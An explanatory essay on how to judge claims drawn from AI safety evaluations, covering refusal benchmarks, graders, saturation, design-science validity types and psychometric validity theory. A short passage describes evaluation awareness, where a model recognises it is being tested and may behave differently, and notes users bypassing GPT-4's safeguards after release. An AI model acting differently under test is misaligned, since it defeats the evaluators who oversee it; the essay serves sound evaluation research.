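# Criterion, causal and context validity in claims about AI safety evaluations

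## What safety evaluations are asked to show

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for harmful or unintended behaviour. In the simplest kind, an evaluator sends a chat assistant requests for help with crimes and counts how often it helps. Other evaluations check whether an agent, a model that works through a long task with tools such as a web browser, breaks a rule along the way. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan's essay for the research organisation GovAI, divides what such tests look for into capabilities, such as the ability to give useful instructions for building a weapon, and tendencies, such as gender bias in rating job applications.

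Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish the results in documents called system cards. Regulators rely on test results too. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *Measurement to Meaning*. Test results are also used in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, observe that safety cases often start from the premise that a model that doesn't show a dangerous capability in tests probably cannot use that capability to do harm.

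These readers want to know about deployed behaviour, meaning what a model does when real users or organisations use it. Nobody can observe that before release, so readers infer it from test results. Chan worries that users expose a model to far more kinds of request than any laboratory can. Extensive testing before release does not remove this problem, and Chan cites GPT-4, whose safeguards users bypassed shortly after its release.

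### From test items to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In a safety benchmark, the items may be harmful requests. The evaluator sends each request to the model, records the reply and has a grader mark it, for instance 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance. The average of these marks is the model's score, here its refusal rate. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% use pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only measure. These proportions don't show how severe the failures are. A reply that names one ingredient of an explosive counts as one failure, the same as a reply with a full working recipe. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks separate levels of severity.

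The grader can be a fixed rule, such as a search of the reply for the words "I can't help with that". This rule always gives the same reply the same mark, but it also counts as a refusal any reply that opens with those words and then supplies the recipe. Many evaluators therefore use an automated judge, a second language model that marks the reply against written instructions. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a judge in the AI company Anthropic's audits that scores each transcript from 1 to 10, after which the company reports the share of transcripts scoring 6 or higher. That percentage depends on both the judge's reading and the choice of cut-off.

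It is often unknown how well graders track what people care about. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examines widely used benchmarks for agents. Three of them (τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench) grade by fixed rules, and it is unsettled whether those rules capture the intended ability. WebArena relies partly on a language model for grading, and nobody has published a comparison of that grader with human graders. A score of 82% on one of these benchmarks does not show that an agent has 82% of the intended ability.

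Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated with a second run, a second judge or a fresh draw of similar items. A reliable score can still mislead. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) links low validity to systematic error, which repetition does not remove because it pushes scores away from the truth in a consistent way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about coverage in noting that a benchmark can reproduce its score while leaving out much of its construct, the attribute it is meant to measure. For example, a model may refuse nearly the same share of a thousand harmful English requests on every run, but that rate is weak evidence of how it will respond to requests in Swahili.

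Some benchmarks also become saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use this term when the best models score so near a benchmark's ceiling, and so near one another, that noise could account for the differences. Their index compares the spread of the top five scores with the expected noise, and it showed high or very high saturation on 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. Saturation may simply mean that the models have mastered the task, but it is a problem when the test has run out of hard items while the models still differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such a problem in a test of influence campaigns. A version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive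 because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. The model may state this recognition in its reply or written reasoning, or, as cheema notes, the recognition may be visible only in the model's internal workings. It matters because a model that recognises a test might behave differently than it would in use. Behaviour in tests can be worse as well as better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

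### Validity belongs to the claim

On the view now standard in educational and psychological testing, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. The common question of whether a benchmark is valid is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the interpretation and use. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) traces this view to the psychologist Samuel Messick, who denied that validity is a property of the test itself. Salaudeen and colleagues concede that some theorists disagree, but professional bodies in the field endorse the view.

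The main example is an AI system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is reasonable to conclude that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because the two kinds of problem draw on overlapping techniques. The same evidence falls well short of showing that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, since human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and the monitoring of one's own thinking. Safety scores have the same limits. A count of harmful replies to requests for medical advice may give a hospital some information about that domain, but a claim that the model is trustworthy would require evidence that the count covers the range of possible harms and fits medical standards.

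Tying validity to claims is useful because a score that does not support a broad conclusion may still support a narrower one. This requires someone to write the conclusion down. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends specifying the inference to be drawn from the score, listing the conditions under which each step of it would hold, and giving evidence on whether those conditions are met. More theoretical inferences depend on more conditions. Scoring is itself a step in the inference, and *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* points out that a score provides no evidence about any part of the output that the grader did not check.

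### One score and three claims

Suppose a developer sends its new chat model 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses 980 of them. The developer then announces that the model will rarely comply with harmful requests in use, that its safety training is the reason, and that this holds for all customers.

The evaluation directly shows only that the model refused 98% of these requests. Yu and colleagues recommend calling such a figure an "observed frequency", because the term "probability" encourages readers to apply it to situations that nobody sampled. If the 1,000 requests are a random draw from a larger pool, the standard error of the refusal rate is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points, and the rate for the whole pool probably lies between 97% and 99%. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this kind of reasoning does not extend to real tasks. A model that correctly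 answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set should do about as well on further questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from the set. Similarly, testing a million more requests from the developer's pool would shrink the interval almost to nothing but would not reduce the uncertainty about requests from outside the pool.

Each part of the announcement goes beyond the pool in a different way. The names for the parts come from the Design Science Validity Framework, which *Validity in Design Science* (Larsen, Lukyanenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced for claims about artifacts in general.

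The claim that the model will rarely comply with harmful requests in use is a criterion claim, a claim about how well something performs against a standard. The relevant evidence is a comparison of the test result with the model's behaviour in deployment, such as its replies to a reviewed sample of harmful requests from real users.

The claim that the model refuses because of its safety training is a causal claim. To support it, the developer would send the same 1,000 requests to a version of the model that is identical except that it lacks this training, and compare the refusals.

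A statement that the result holds for all customers is a context claim. Supporting it requires refusal rates measured in customers' actual settings, with their own languages, instructions and tools.

"Rarely" can also refer to either a rate per harmful request or a rate per request of any kind. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real traffic that such requests make up. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the fictional model's 2% failure rate holds in use, the result is one harmful reply per 50,000 requests, or 20 a day at a million requests a day. Their example uses an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. The estimated exposure is about six times as high for hateful or toxic content, because the model refused those requests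 slightly less often and they are more common. The calculation accounts for how often harmful requests arrive, but it takes the refusal rate from the benchmark, so it assumes the agreement between test and use that the criterion claim asserts.

One of the three claims can be true while another is false. The model might rarely comply with harmful requests in use because a separate filter blocks most of them before they reach it. The criterion claim would then hold, but the causal claim would fail. Or the training might produce the refusals, but only in the languages it covered.

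A safety evaluation's score describes a model together with everything the evaluator put around it. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as a single set of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) with two levels of safeguards, and its system card states which configuration the company used for each test. The card also reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation on Anthropic's own site. A customer who builds a product on the same model with a different system prompt cannot assume the improved result. Capability tests show that such effects can be large. Barnett and Thiergart recount that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common type of software vulnerability) in one benchmark, but 71% after a single attempt when another team gave it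 better supporting software.

### Claims about the model and claims about the evaluation

Every part of the developer's announcement is a claim about the AI model. A statement such as "this refusal score predicts deployed behaviour" is a claim about the evaluation itself. The two are easy to confuse because the same data can support both kinds of claim.

Suppose the developer later reviews 500 harmful requests from real users and finds that the model refused 450, or 90%. This is evidence about the model, and it counts against the word "rarely", since one harmful request in ten succeeded. It is also evidence about the evaluation, because the benchmark overstated this model's refusal rate by eight percentage points. Results from one model can't show whether the benchmark predicts deployed behaviour in general, and the answer may depend on what the benchmark is used to predict. If ten models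 each refused eight points less often in use than on the benchmark, a buyer who treated the score as a forecast of the refusal rate would be wrong about all ten, but one who used the scores to pick the safer of two models would be right every time.

Chan proposes "prediction evaluations" as a way to directly examine the step from test to behaviour. A developer sees a model's results on one set of tests and must predict its results on a second set without running those tests. A developer whose yes-or-no predictions are right about half the time has shown little grasp of how the first results generalise, however safe those results looked. The method is limited because it checks forecasts of further tests, not of deployed behaviour. Chan also acknowledges that running a wider range of tests might be as useful as predicting their results.

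For some dangers, there is not yet an accepted standard to check a test against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges evaluations by several kinds of validity but omits criterion validity, on the grounds that no established gold-standard measures exist for the attributes in question. Developers still make claims about their models based on such tests.

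Larsen and colleagues define design science as research that develops new artifacts (things people make, such as software, methods and models), and knowledge of how to design them, to solve problems for people, organisations and societies. A test is an artifact because somebody chose its items, scoring rule and grader for a purpose, and Larsen and colleagues class psychologists' tests and questionnaires as "measurement artifacts". An AI model is also an artifact, so criterion, causal and context claims can be about the benchmark as well as the model it tests.

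## The Design Science Validity Framework

Design science researchers have long evaluated the artifacts they build, but they have not agreed on what an evaluation has to establish. Larsen and colleagues, who published their framework in the journal *MIS Quarterly*, found that the field's best-known guides explain when to evaluate an artifact and which techniques to use, but not how the resulting evidence justifies a claim. They also asked 11 experienced design scientists how they had validated a recent project. Most described a procedure, such as a laboratory experiment, and said little about the claim it supported.

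Larsen and colleagues advise researchers to state their claims explicitly. They define validity in design science as "the extent to which knowledge claims about a focal artifact are supported by evidence". The focal artifact is the made thing the claim is about. A reference entity is whatever the researcher compares it with, such as a rival product, a person doing the same job or an altered version of the artifact. The evaluation procedure is the set of tasks that produces the evidence, usually by comparing the two.

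In this framework, a reference entity always exists, even for the most original inventions, because people had some earlier way of doing the job. Validity is also a matter of degree, partly because some reference entities are a harder test than others. One research team compared its search engine for academic papers with EBSCO Host, a library database. Another team compared its engine with both EBSCO Host and Google Scholar. Larsen and colleagues consider the second team's claim stronger because Google Scholar is generally acknowledged as the state of the art.

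### An example from aircraft maintenance

Larsen and colleagues illustrate these terms with a tool for aircraft technicians. *A decision support framework and prototype for aircraft dispatch assessment* (Koornneef, Verhagen and Curran, 2020) describes the problem the tool addresses. When an aircraft lands with an unexpected fault, a technician must decide whether it can safely make its next flight. The relevant manuals contain thousands of tasks, and for a narrow-body aircraft the technician typically has no more than 30 minutes for both the decision and the repair.

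The tool is the focal artifact, and the claim is that technicians find the right instructions faster with it. The reference entity is a search through a PDF of the maintenance manual, which is the usual practice in many places. For the evaluation procedure, Koornneef and colleagues had 17 advanced trainees solve six problems each by both methods, in random order, for a total of 204 searches. The average time to find the correct document was 203 seconds with the PDF and 55 with the tool, a reduction of 73%. Accuracy was similar, with the correct document found in 89 of 102 searches with the PDF and 91 of 102 with the tool.

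This is evidence for a criterion claim, but only for part of the tool. The trainees used a simplified version that ranked sections of the manual by how well they matched a typed query, without the steps in which the full tool reads a defect report and works out the possible repairs. Koornneef and colleagues expect the full tool to be faster still, because a defect report points to the relevant tasks more precisely than a typed query does. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

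A causal claim would attribute the time saved to one part of the tool. Larsen and colleagues suggest a further experiment to find which parts contribute most to the speed. A researcher could, for instance, keep the search box but list the results in page order instead of by relevance. If searches then took as long as they did with the PDF, the relevance ranking would account for the time saved.

A context claim would be about where the saving holds. The trainees worked in a classroom, without the pressures of an airport. Koornneef and colleagues also tried the tool in a more realistic setting, TAP Air Portugal's maintenance facilities in Lisbon, where three technicians worked through a simulated fault in a wing anti-ice valve five times. Observations and interviews there suggested that the tool could cut decision time from 15 minutes to 15 seconds. This saving is larger than the one in the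 classroom, but it rests on a weaker comparison because the researchers could not get an accurate baseline for current practice in Lisbon.

### The types of validity

Larsen and colleagues sort validity first by the kind of claim and then mainly by the reference entity. Criterion and causal validity each divide into efficacy validity, which compares what things produce or how well they perform, and characteristic validity, which compares their features. Context validity divides by setting. The framework's term for a setting is "sociotechnical system", meaning people together with the technology and organisation around them.

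| Type | What the claim concerns | What the researcher compares or examines |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion efficacy: predictive | The artifact's performance | Its accuracy against results that came into existence after the data used to create it |
| Criterion efficacy: concurrent | The artifact's performance | Its performance against a standard's outputs from the same period as that data |
| Criterion characteristic: instance | The artifact's features | Its features against those of a working standard, such as a product or a process |
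| Criterion characteristic: theory | The artifact's features | Its features against those of a theory that serves as the standard |
| Criterion characteristic: model | The artifact's features | Its features against those of a model that serves as the standard |
| Criterion characteristic: method | The artifact's features | Its features against those of a method that serves as the standard |
| Causal efficacy | The effect of one part on the artifact's performance | The artifact's performance against that of a version missing the part |
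| Causal characteristic | The features of one part | Those features against the features of a version missing the part |
| Context: ecological | A criterion or causal claim in the intended setting | Results from a setting that corresponds to the real one |
| Context: external | A criterion or causal claim across settings | Results from more than one setting |

Criterion validity is the extent to which a comparison with a reference entity "argued to represent a standard" supports a claim. The word "argued" means that researchers must justify their choice of standard, and the framework provides no test of whether that standard is good.

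Predictive and concurrent validity differ in when the reference results occurred. Suppose a shop builds a forecasting model from its sales between 2020 and 2023. Comparing the forecasts with sales in 2024 tests predictive validity. If the shop instead withholds a random tenth of the 2020 to 2023 sales and compares the model's estimates with those, it tests concurrent validity, even though the model was built without them.

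Characteristic validity usually depends on someone's judgement. Researchers need characteristic validity when the reference entity produces no outputs, as with a theory, or when two outputs are hard to compare directly, as with those of two generative AI systems. They also need it when the contribution lies in a feature such as the interface, or when people judge the artifact against their experience of similar ones.

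Criterion validity has four characteristic types, each with its own kind of standard. In an example of instance validity, one team asked an organisation to estimate how much money a new system saved compared with its existing process. In an example of theory validity, the builders of a citizen-science platform (a site where volunteers report observations) claimed that its features matched the principles of a design theory. Model validity applies when a programmer checks that a simulation's code faithfully represents the experts' conceptual model of, say, an ecosystem. In the example of method validity, the designers of a protocol for authenticating radio-frequency tags used a formal proof to compare it with the strongest existing security requirement.

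To test causal validity, a researcher alters the artifact. Larsen and colleagues' formal definitions mention only removing the part being tested, but elsewhere they also allow replacing it. Machine learning researchers call this an ablation study. The characteristic version of the test works the same way but relies on judgement. One team built two versions of a tool for designing business systems, with and without a form of support drawn from speech act theory. Participants completed a design task, and experts compared the number of errors they saw in the resulting designs.

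The main example of context validity is an app that teaches financial literacy. Its designers developed it with participants in Cambodia, in the setting where people would use it, which gave their claims ecological validity. They later adapted it for Nepal, and its success there added external validity.

### The order of claims

Larsen and colleagues expect every design science project to make at least one criterion claim. A causal claim requires a criterion claim established in the same study or an earlier one. A context claim requires an established criterion or causal claim.

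This order follows from what the claims mean. A causal claim attributes a benefit to one part of an artifact, so the benefit must exist. A context claim specifies where a benefit holds, or where a part contributes to it. If the trainees had needed 203 seconds with both methods, there would have been no time saving to attribute to the ranking or to look for at a second airline.

The rule is less convincing when the parts of an artifact work against one another. Good ranking might save a technician a minute, only for a confusing screen to waste it. The tool would be no faster than the PDF, but it would still be true that its ranking saves time. A researcher could fit this case into the framework by choosing a different standard, such as the same tool without the ranking, but then the criterion claim and the causal claim would rest on the same comparison.

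A very novel artifact may need only a criterion claim, because nobody yet knows enough about it to say why or where else it works. All the papers Larsen and colleagues surveyed made criterion claims, while 50% made causal claims and 14% made context claims. The last figure may be low because some authors had evidence for context claims that they never stated. A context claim can also limit where an artifact is expected to help. The builders of the citizen-science platform claimed that their way of collecting data suited open-ended tasks in large projects, but expected no benefit for closed-ended tasks done by paid online workers.

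### Why registered predictions are stronger evidence

According to Larsen and colleagues, predictive validity is strongest when researchers register their predictions before the reference entity generates its results. Registering a prediction means depositing a time-stamped copy that nobody can alter later. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) explains what can go wrong without such a record.

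The first danger is leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model. A researcher may include test examples in the training data by mistake. More subtly, a researcher may find a model's test accuracy disappointing, adjust the model and test it again on the same data. The second accuracy figure is then a biased estimate of performance on new cases, because the first result guided the adjustment.

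Researchers can also choose how to frame the problem after they have seen the results of each framing. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. With the same data and type of model, a researcher can predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a post will get at least ten shares, but can explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares. The first task is easy because few posts reach ten shares, so a model that always predicts "no" is nearly always right. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result without misusing the test data.

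Hofman and colleagues propose that researchers register their plans twice. Before training a model, the researcher registers the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods that will serve as a baseline. The researcher registers again after training but before the final test. Hofman and colleagues tried this procedure with machine learning researchers and concluded that several of them might otherwise have produced biased estimates. They acknowledge that registration does not prevent researchers from making choices in light of the data, but it discourages this by letting readers see which choices were made in advance.

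Hofman and colleagues have researchers register a plan, whereas Larsen and colleagues refer to registering the predictions themselves. Registering a prediction before the event rules out leakage from its outcome, but a researcher could still wait for the results and then report whichever measure of accuracy looked best. A registered plan prevents that, or at least exposes it. Larsen and colleagues observe that design scientists more often use later data that already exist and withhold them from the artifact. If any of those data reach the artifact, the test no longer rules out leakage.

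### Building and testing the framework

Larsen and colleagues first collected the types of validity that other researchers had named. Over three years, a team examined about 7,500 sources by hand and recorded 2,418 candidates. Many were duplicates, and some shared a name but differed in meaning. Sorting reduced them to 418 distinct types, and a search of 6,083 journal articles added only 23 more. The team then dropped 158 types for which it could not find five definitions from different sources, and 11 others that had no clear definition or did not concern research.

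Two of the researchers judged that 79 of the remaining types applied to claims about artifacts. After removing umbrella terms, they had 70 definitions to place in the framework, just over half of them from engineering and computer science. Two coders working separately agreed on 79.2% of the placements and settled the others by discussion. The coders placed every definition, but the published listing has only about 40 names because Larsen and colleagues left out metrics such as precision and recall, which give numbers that may support a claim but contain no claim themselves.

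They also tested the framework on evaluations that researchers had actually carried out. From 527 design science papers they drew 32 at random and identified 79 descriptions of evaluations. Two coders then assigned each description to a type and agreed in 76.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.703 implies a pₑ of about 0.20. Most disagreements were about what a paper's authors had meant to claim, which supports the advice to state claims explicitly. But both coders had helped create the framework, so their agreement does not show that other people would apply it the same way.

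Larsen and colleagues twice asked outsiders to try the framework. Fifteen participants at a regional workshop used an early version to sort four definitions and four evaluations. After some found it quite complex, Larsen and colleagues simplified it and added a procedure for choosing among the types. The 11 design scientists then attended an hour-long online presentation, applied the framework to their own projects and completed a survey. On a seven-point scale, they rated its usefulness 5.64 on average and their intention to use it 6.15.

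These ratings are favourable, but they measure first impressions, because the participants had known the framework for only about an hour. Their intention to use it is not evidence that it improves research. Larsen and colleagues report that the usefulness score rises to 6.14 without one outlying question, which reflected a worry that the framework would slow research down. That question should stay in the average because participants raised the same worry in their comments.

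### Gaps in the evidence

None of the published definitions fell under either causal type. Larsen and colleagues think earlier writers neglected these types, which gives design science an opportunity. The sampled papers support this view, since 24 of the evaluations tested how part of an artifact affected its performance. Researchers evidently make such comparisons often, even if the validity literature has no separate name for them.

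Theory validity and model validity have less support because neither occurred in the 32 sampled papers. Larsen and colleagues cite examples from elsewhere, including a focus group of emergency responders who judged whether a shared vocabulary covered their communication needs. These examples show that the types can occur, but not that they are common.

The coders also made little use of the finer distinctions in the sample. They placed 19 evaluations under criterion efficacy validity in general, but only three under predictive validity and four under concurrent validity. Larsen and colleagues say that the general term may be taken to mean concurrent validity in casual use. This is convenient, but it blurs the difference in timing between concurrent and predictive validity.

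The framework can also classify a definition in a way that loses part of its meaning. One example is instantiation validity, an earlier idea from two of the framework's authors. *Artifact Sampling* (Lukyanenko, Samuel and Parsons, 2018) divides it into an inner and an outer part. The inner part concerns whether an artifact faithfully embodies a theory. A study of relational databases would lack it if the researchers had used another kind of database. The outer part concerns whether the conclusions follow from all the evidence in a study, which may include several artifacts and methods. The framework classifies the whole idea under theory validity. This suits the inner part but not the outer part, which is a judgement about a body of evidence rather than a comparison with a theory.

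Larsen and colleagues also applied the framework to itself. They claimed that design scientists would find it useful, that it could represent existing evaluations and validity types from several disciplines, and that it contained no unnecessary parts. They described the evidence for the first three claims as support for model validity, and one of the standards they used was the experts' own idea of a good framework. The exercise helps show how to use the scheme, but it is weak evidence that the scheme is correct, because the same researchers chose the categories, the claims and the rules for deciding whether the evidence was sufficient.

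The fourth claim has a further problem. An earlier version of the framework included "requirement validity", for comparisons with a list of requirements or with users' expectations. To test whether they needed this category, Larsen and colleagues reclassified two definitions and seven evaluations they had placed in it. They assigned five of the evaluations to model validity and two to instance validity, and concluded that the category was unnecessary. Yet their count for the sampled papers includes no cases of model validity. The seven evaluations may have come from other papers, or the count may predate the change, but the article does not explain the discrepancy. Larsen and colleagues also did not try removing theory validity or model validity, the two types they had most reason to question, given the sample. They kept both because theories and models are recognised kinds of artifact.

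The experts also feared that reviewers would disagree about which types a paper needed and would use the framework to block publication or demand burdensome extra work. Larsen and colleagues respond that nobody should use it to justify "excessive validations". Reviewers may ask for another evaluation if the existing one does not match the claim. If they find the contribution too small, they may ask for a further claim and evidence for it. Otherwise a single suitable type of validity may be enough. Researchers should support every claim they make, but the framework does not require them to make every claim it covers. Each research community still has to decide how much evidence is sufficient.

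### A rival scheme

*Artifact Validity in Design Science Research (DSR)* (Kroop, 2025) proposes five types of validity, developed partly through supervising master's theses. Technical validity means that an artifact works without faults, and design validity means that it is clear and pleasing to use. Purpose validity means that the artifact achieves its goal and that the result is due to the artifact. Generalization means that the success would recur elsewhere. Instrument validity means that the evaluation's tools, such as surveys, log files and tests, measure what they are supposed to measure.

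Kroop makes instrument validity and purpose validity mandatory, while the need for the other three types depends on the project. The example for instrument validity is a dashboard that measures student engagement by time spent on a task. If technical errors leave some students inactive, the dashboard wrongly records them as less engaged, and any conclusion drawn from that data may be wrong too.

Larsen and colleagues have no separate validity type for the accuracy of measurements. In the aircraft experiment, researchers timed the PDF searches by hand, while the computer timed the searches made with the tool. This difference can hardly explain a gap of 148 seconds, but no step in the framework's order of claims requires an evaluator to check. A researcher could choose to check by treating the stopwatch as a focal artifact and making a criterion claim about its accuracy.

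Kroop's scheme is less precise about causes. Its purpose validity combines two questions that Larsen and colleagues separate, whether an artifact achieves its goal and what produced the result. It also attributes the result to the artifact as a whole, so a study could satisfy it without identifying the part responsible. There is also less evidence for the scheme. Kroop used it to score three older guides to design science and found instrument validity and design validity the least developed, but one person assigned all the scores and nobody checked them independently.

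## Validity in psychometrics, and how its terms differ from the framework's

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure abilities, attitudes and other mental attributes. It deals mainly with whether a score measures what its users think it measures, a question that psychologists and educational researchers have argued about for roughly a century. The Design Science Validity Framework leaves this question to the individual researcher. It uses several of the same terms as psychometrics, including "criterion", "predictive" and "external", but often with different meanings.

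### Agreement with an outside outcome

Early testers treated validity as agreement with an outside measure. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* gives Bingham's 1937 definition of validity as the correlation of test scores with "some other objective measure of that which the test is used to measure". Testers assumed that each person had a definite amount of the attribute and that the outside measure, called the criterion, gave its real value. In 1946 the psychologist J. P. Guilford even wrote that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates.

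In psychometrics, criterion-related validity covers both predictive and concurrent validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the usual procedure for studying them. An investigator gives people the test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome for the same people and computes the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the two sets of figures rise and fall together. If the outcome comes some time after the test, the study concerns predictive validity. If both measurements happen at about the same time, it concerns concurrent validity, which matters when someone wants to replace a slow procedure with a quicker one, such as dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test.

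In such a study, the test itself may be of no interest. Cronbach and Meehl note that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Similarly, a company buying a chat model does not care how the model answers a fixed list of requests.

### What a correlation can hide

Unreliable measurement lowers a correlation, an effect known as attenuation. Charles Spearman, a founder of psychometrics, worked out the size of the effect in 1904. Suppose that each observed score is a true score plus random error, and that the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to one another. A correlation is the covariance of two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random errors leave the covariance unchanged but increase both standard deviations, so the correlation falls. Reliability here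 is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores, which gives:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

A test with a reliability of 0.9 and a criterion with a reliability of 0.5 will have an observed correlation of 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.54, if their true correlation is 0.8. Most of the loss comes from the criterion's low reliability. A perfectly reliable test would raise the observed correlation only to 0.57, whereas a perfectly reliable criterion would raise it to 0.76.

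Researchers can run the formula backwards to estimate the true correlation, but they need good estimates of reliability. If they put the criterion's reliability at 0.3 when it is really 0.5, the "corrected" correlation comes to 1.03, which is impossible. An employer should also be careful with a correlation corrected for errors in the test, because hiring decisions use the scores as they are, errors included.

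A correlation also shrinks when the sample covers a narrow range of scores. A university that admits only applicants with high entrance scores can compare those scores with later grades only for the students it admitted. These students differ little in their scores, so effort, health and other influences account for more of the differences in their grades. If the university selected on the test alone, and the relation is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, the correlation among the admitted students is:

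restricted r = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of scores among admitted students divided by that among all applicants. If r is 0.6 and u is 0.5, the university would observe a correlation of only 0.35. It might conclude that the test has little use, even though the test would still sort the full pool of applicants fairly well.

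Criterion contamination occurs when something irrelevant influences the outcome measure, which can raise or lower its correlation with test scores. If supervisors see new employees' test scores before rating their work, the scores may influence the ratings and produce a high correlation even if the test doesn't predict job performance. If the outcome is monthly sales and some employees happen to get richer territories, the correlation will probably be too low. Both errors are systematic, so repeating the measurement would not reveal them.

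### Constructs and the laws around them

Corrections for these problems assume that a sound criterion exists, but many personality tests have none. Cronbach and Meehl wrote their paper after serving on an American Psychological Association committee that spent 1950 to 1954 deciding what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. They describe a psychologist who uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion for testing whether patients who count the dots in a printed figure are compulsively rigid. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so there is little reason to trust the rating over the test.

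Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity becomes the issue whenever testers accept no outcome as an adequate definition of the attribute, and no set of tasks either. (Where they do accept a set of tasks, they can sample items from it systematically, which is the basis of content validity.)

A construct gets its meaning from what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, a system of laws that connect it with other constructs and, at some points, with things people can observe. Suppose that scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation can be used to forecast sweating without interpretation, but saying that X measures proneness to anxiety is an interpretation, and X might measure academic ambition instead.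 In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on X also correlate 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fraternity brothers, and patients with anxiety states score higher on average than people without a diagnosis. Scores have almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims. All of these results are consistent with a theory of anxiety, whereas a test of ambition should have shown some relation to vocational aims.

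Other evidence can come from experiments that change the attribute, or from watching how people arrive at their answers. For example, observers might find that many errors on a mathematics test come from misreading the question, which would suggest that the test partly measures reading. Scores can also match group membership too closely. Churchgoers should score higher than non-churchgoers on a scale of attitudes to the church, but a perfect split would suggest that the scale measures attendance instead.

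The network also explains how one construct can support predictions that no single criterion would cover. Psychologists built one scale of a well-known personality inventory from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed as psychopathic. It later turned out that hunters who had carelessly shot someone also scored high on it, as did professional actors. Cronbach and Meehl report that clinicians familiar with the scale would have guessed both results, and invite readers to write a short behavioural definition that fits both groups.

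A failed prediction alone does not show whether the test fails to measure the construct, the theory is wrong or the experiment was poor. Cronbach and Meehl let investigators revise the theory, provided they test the revision on fresh data. They also admit that psychology works with "crude, half-explicit formulations", and a loose theory makes it easy to explain away results that count against a favoured test. Evidence also won't resolve disagreements between people who mean different things by the same word. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, a result that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. People who disagree about what makes a request harmful will have the same trouble with a refusal benchmark. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes replacing nomological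 networks with more pragmatic theories, which researchers would judge by how well they explain, and separating the evaluation of a theory from the validation of a test.

Construct validity is a matter of degree, and Cronbach and Meehl show how to put rough bounds on it. Suppose a psychologist defines creativity as independent of knowledge. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of its reliable variance (0.40 squared) is unrelated to creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that captures creativity imperfectly, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. That share would then lie between 36% and 84%.

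### Separating a trait from the method

Two measures can agree because they share a format. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test as a combination of a trait and a method, both of which affect the scores. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Evidence is discriminant when measures of different traits do not agree closely. The paper places reliability and validity on one continuum, where reliability is agreement between very similar methods of measuring the same trait and validity is agreement between very different ones.

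A researcher can examine both kinds of evidence at once by measuring several traits, each by several methods, and tabulating all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero, and more strongly than measures of different traits, whether those share a method or not. The pattern of correlations among the traits should also be similar whichever methods are used.

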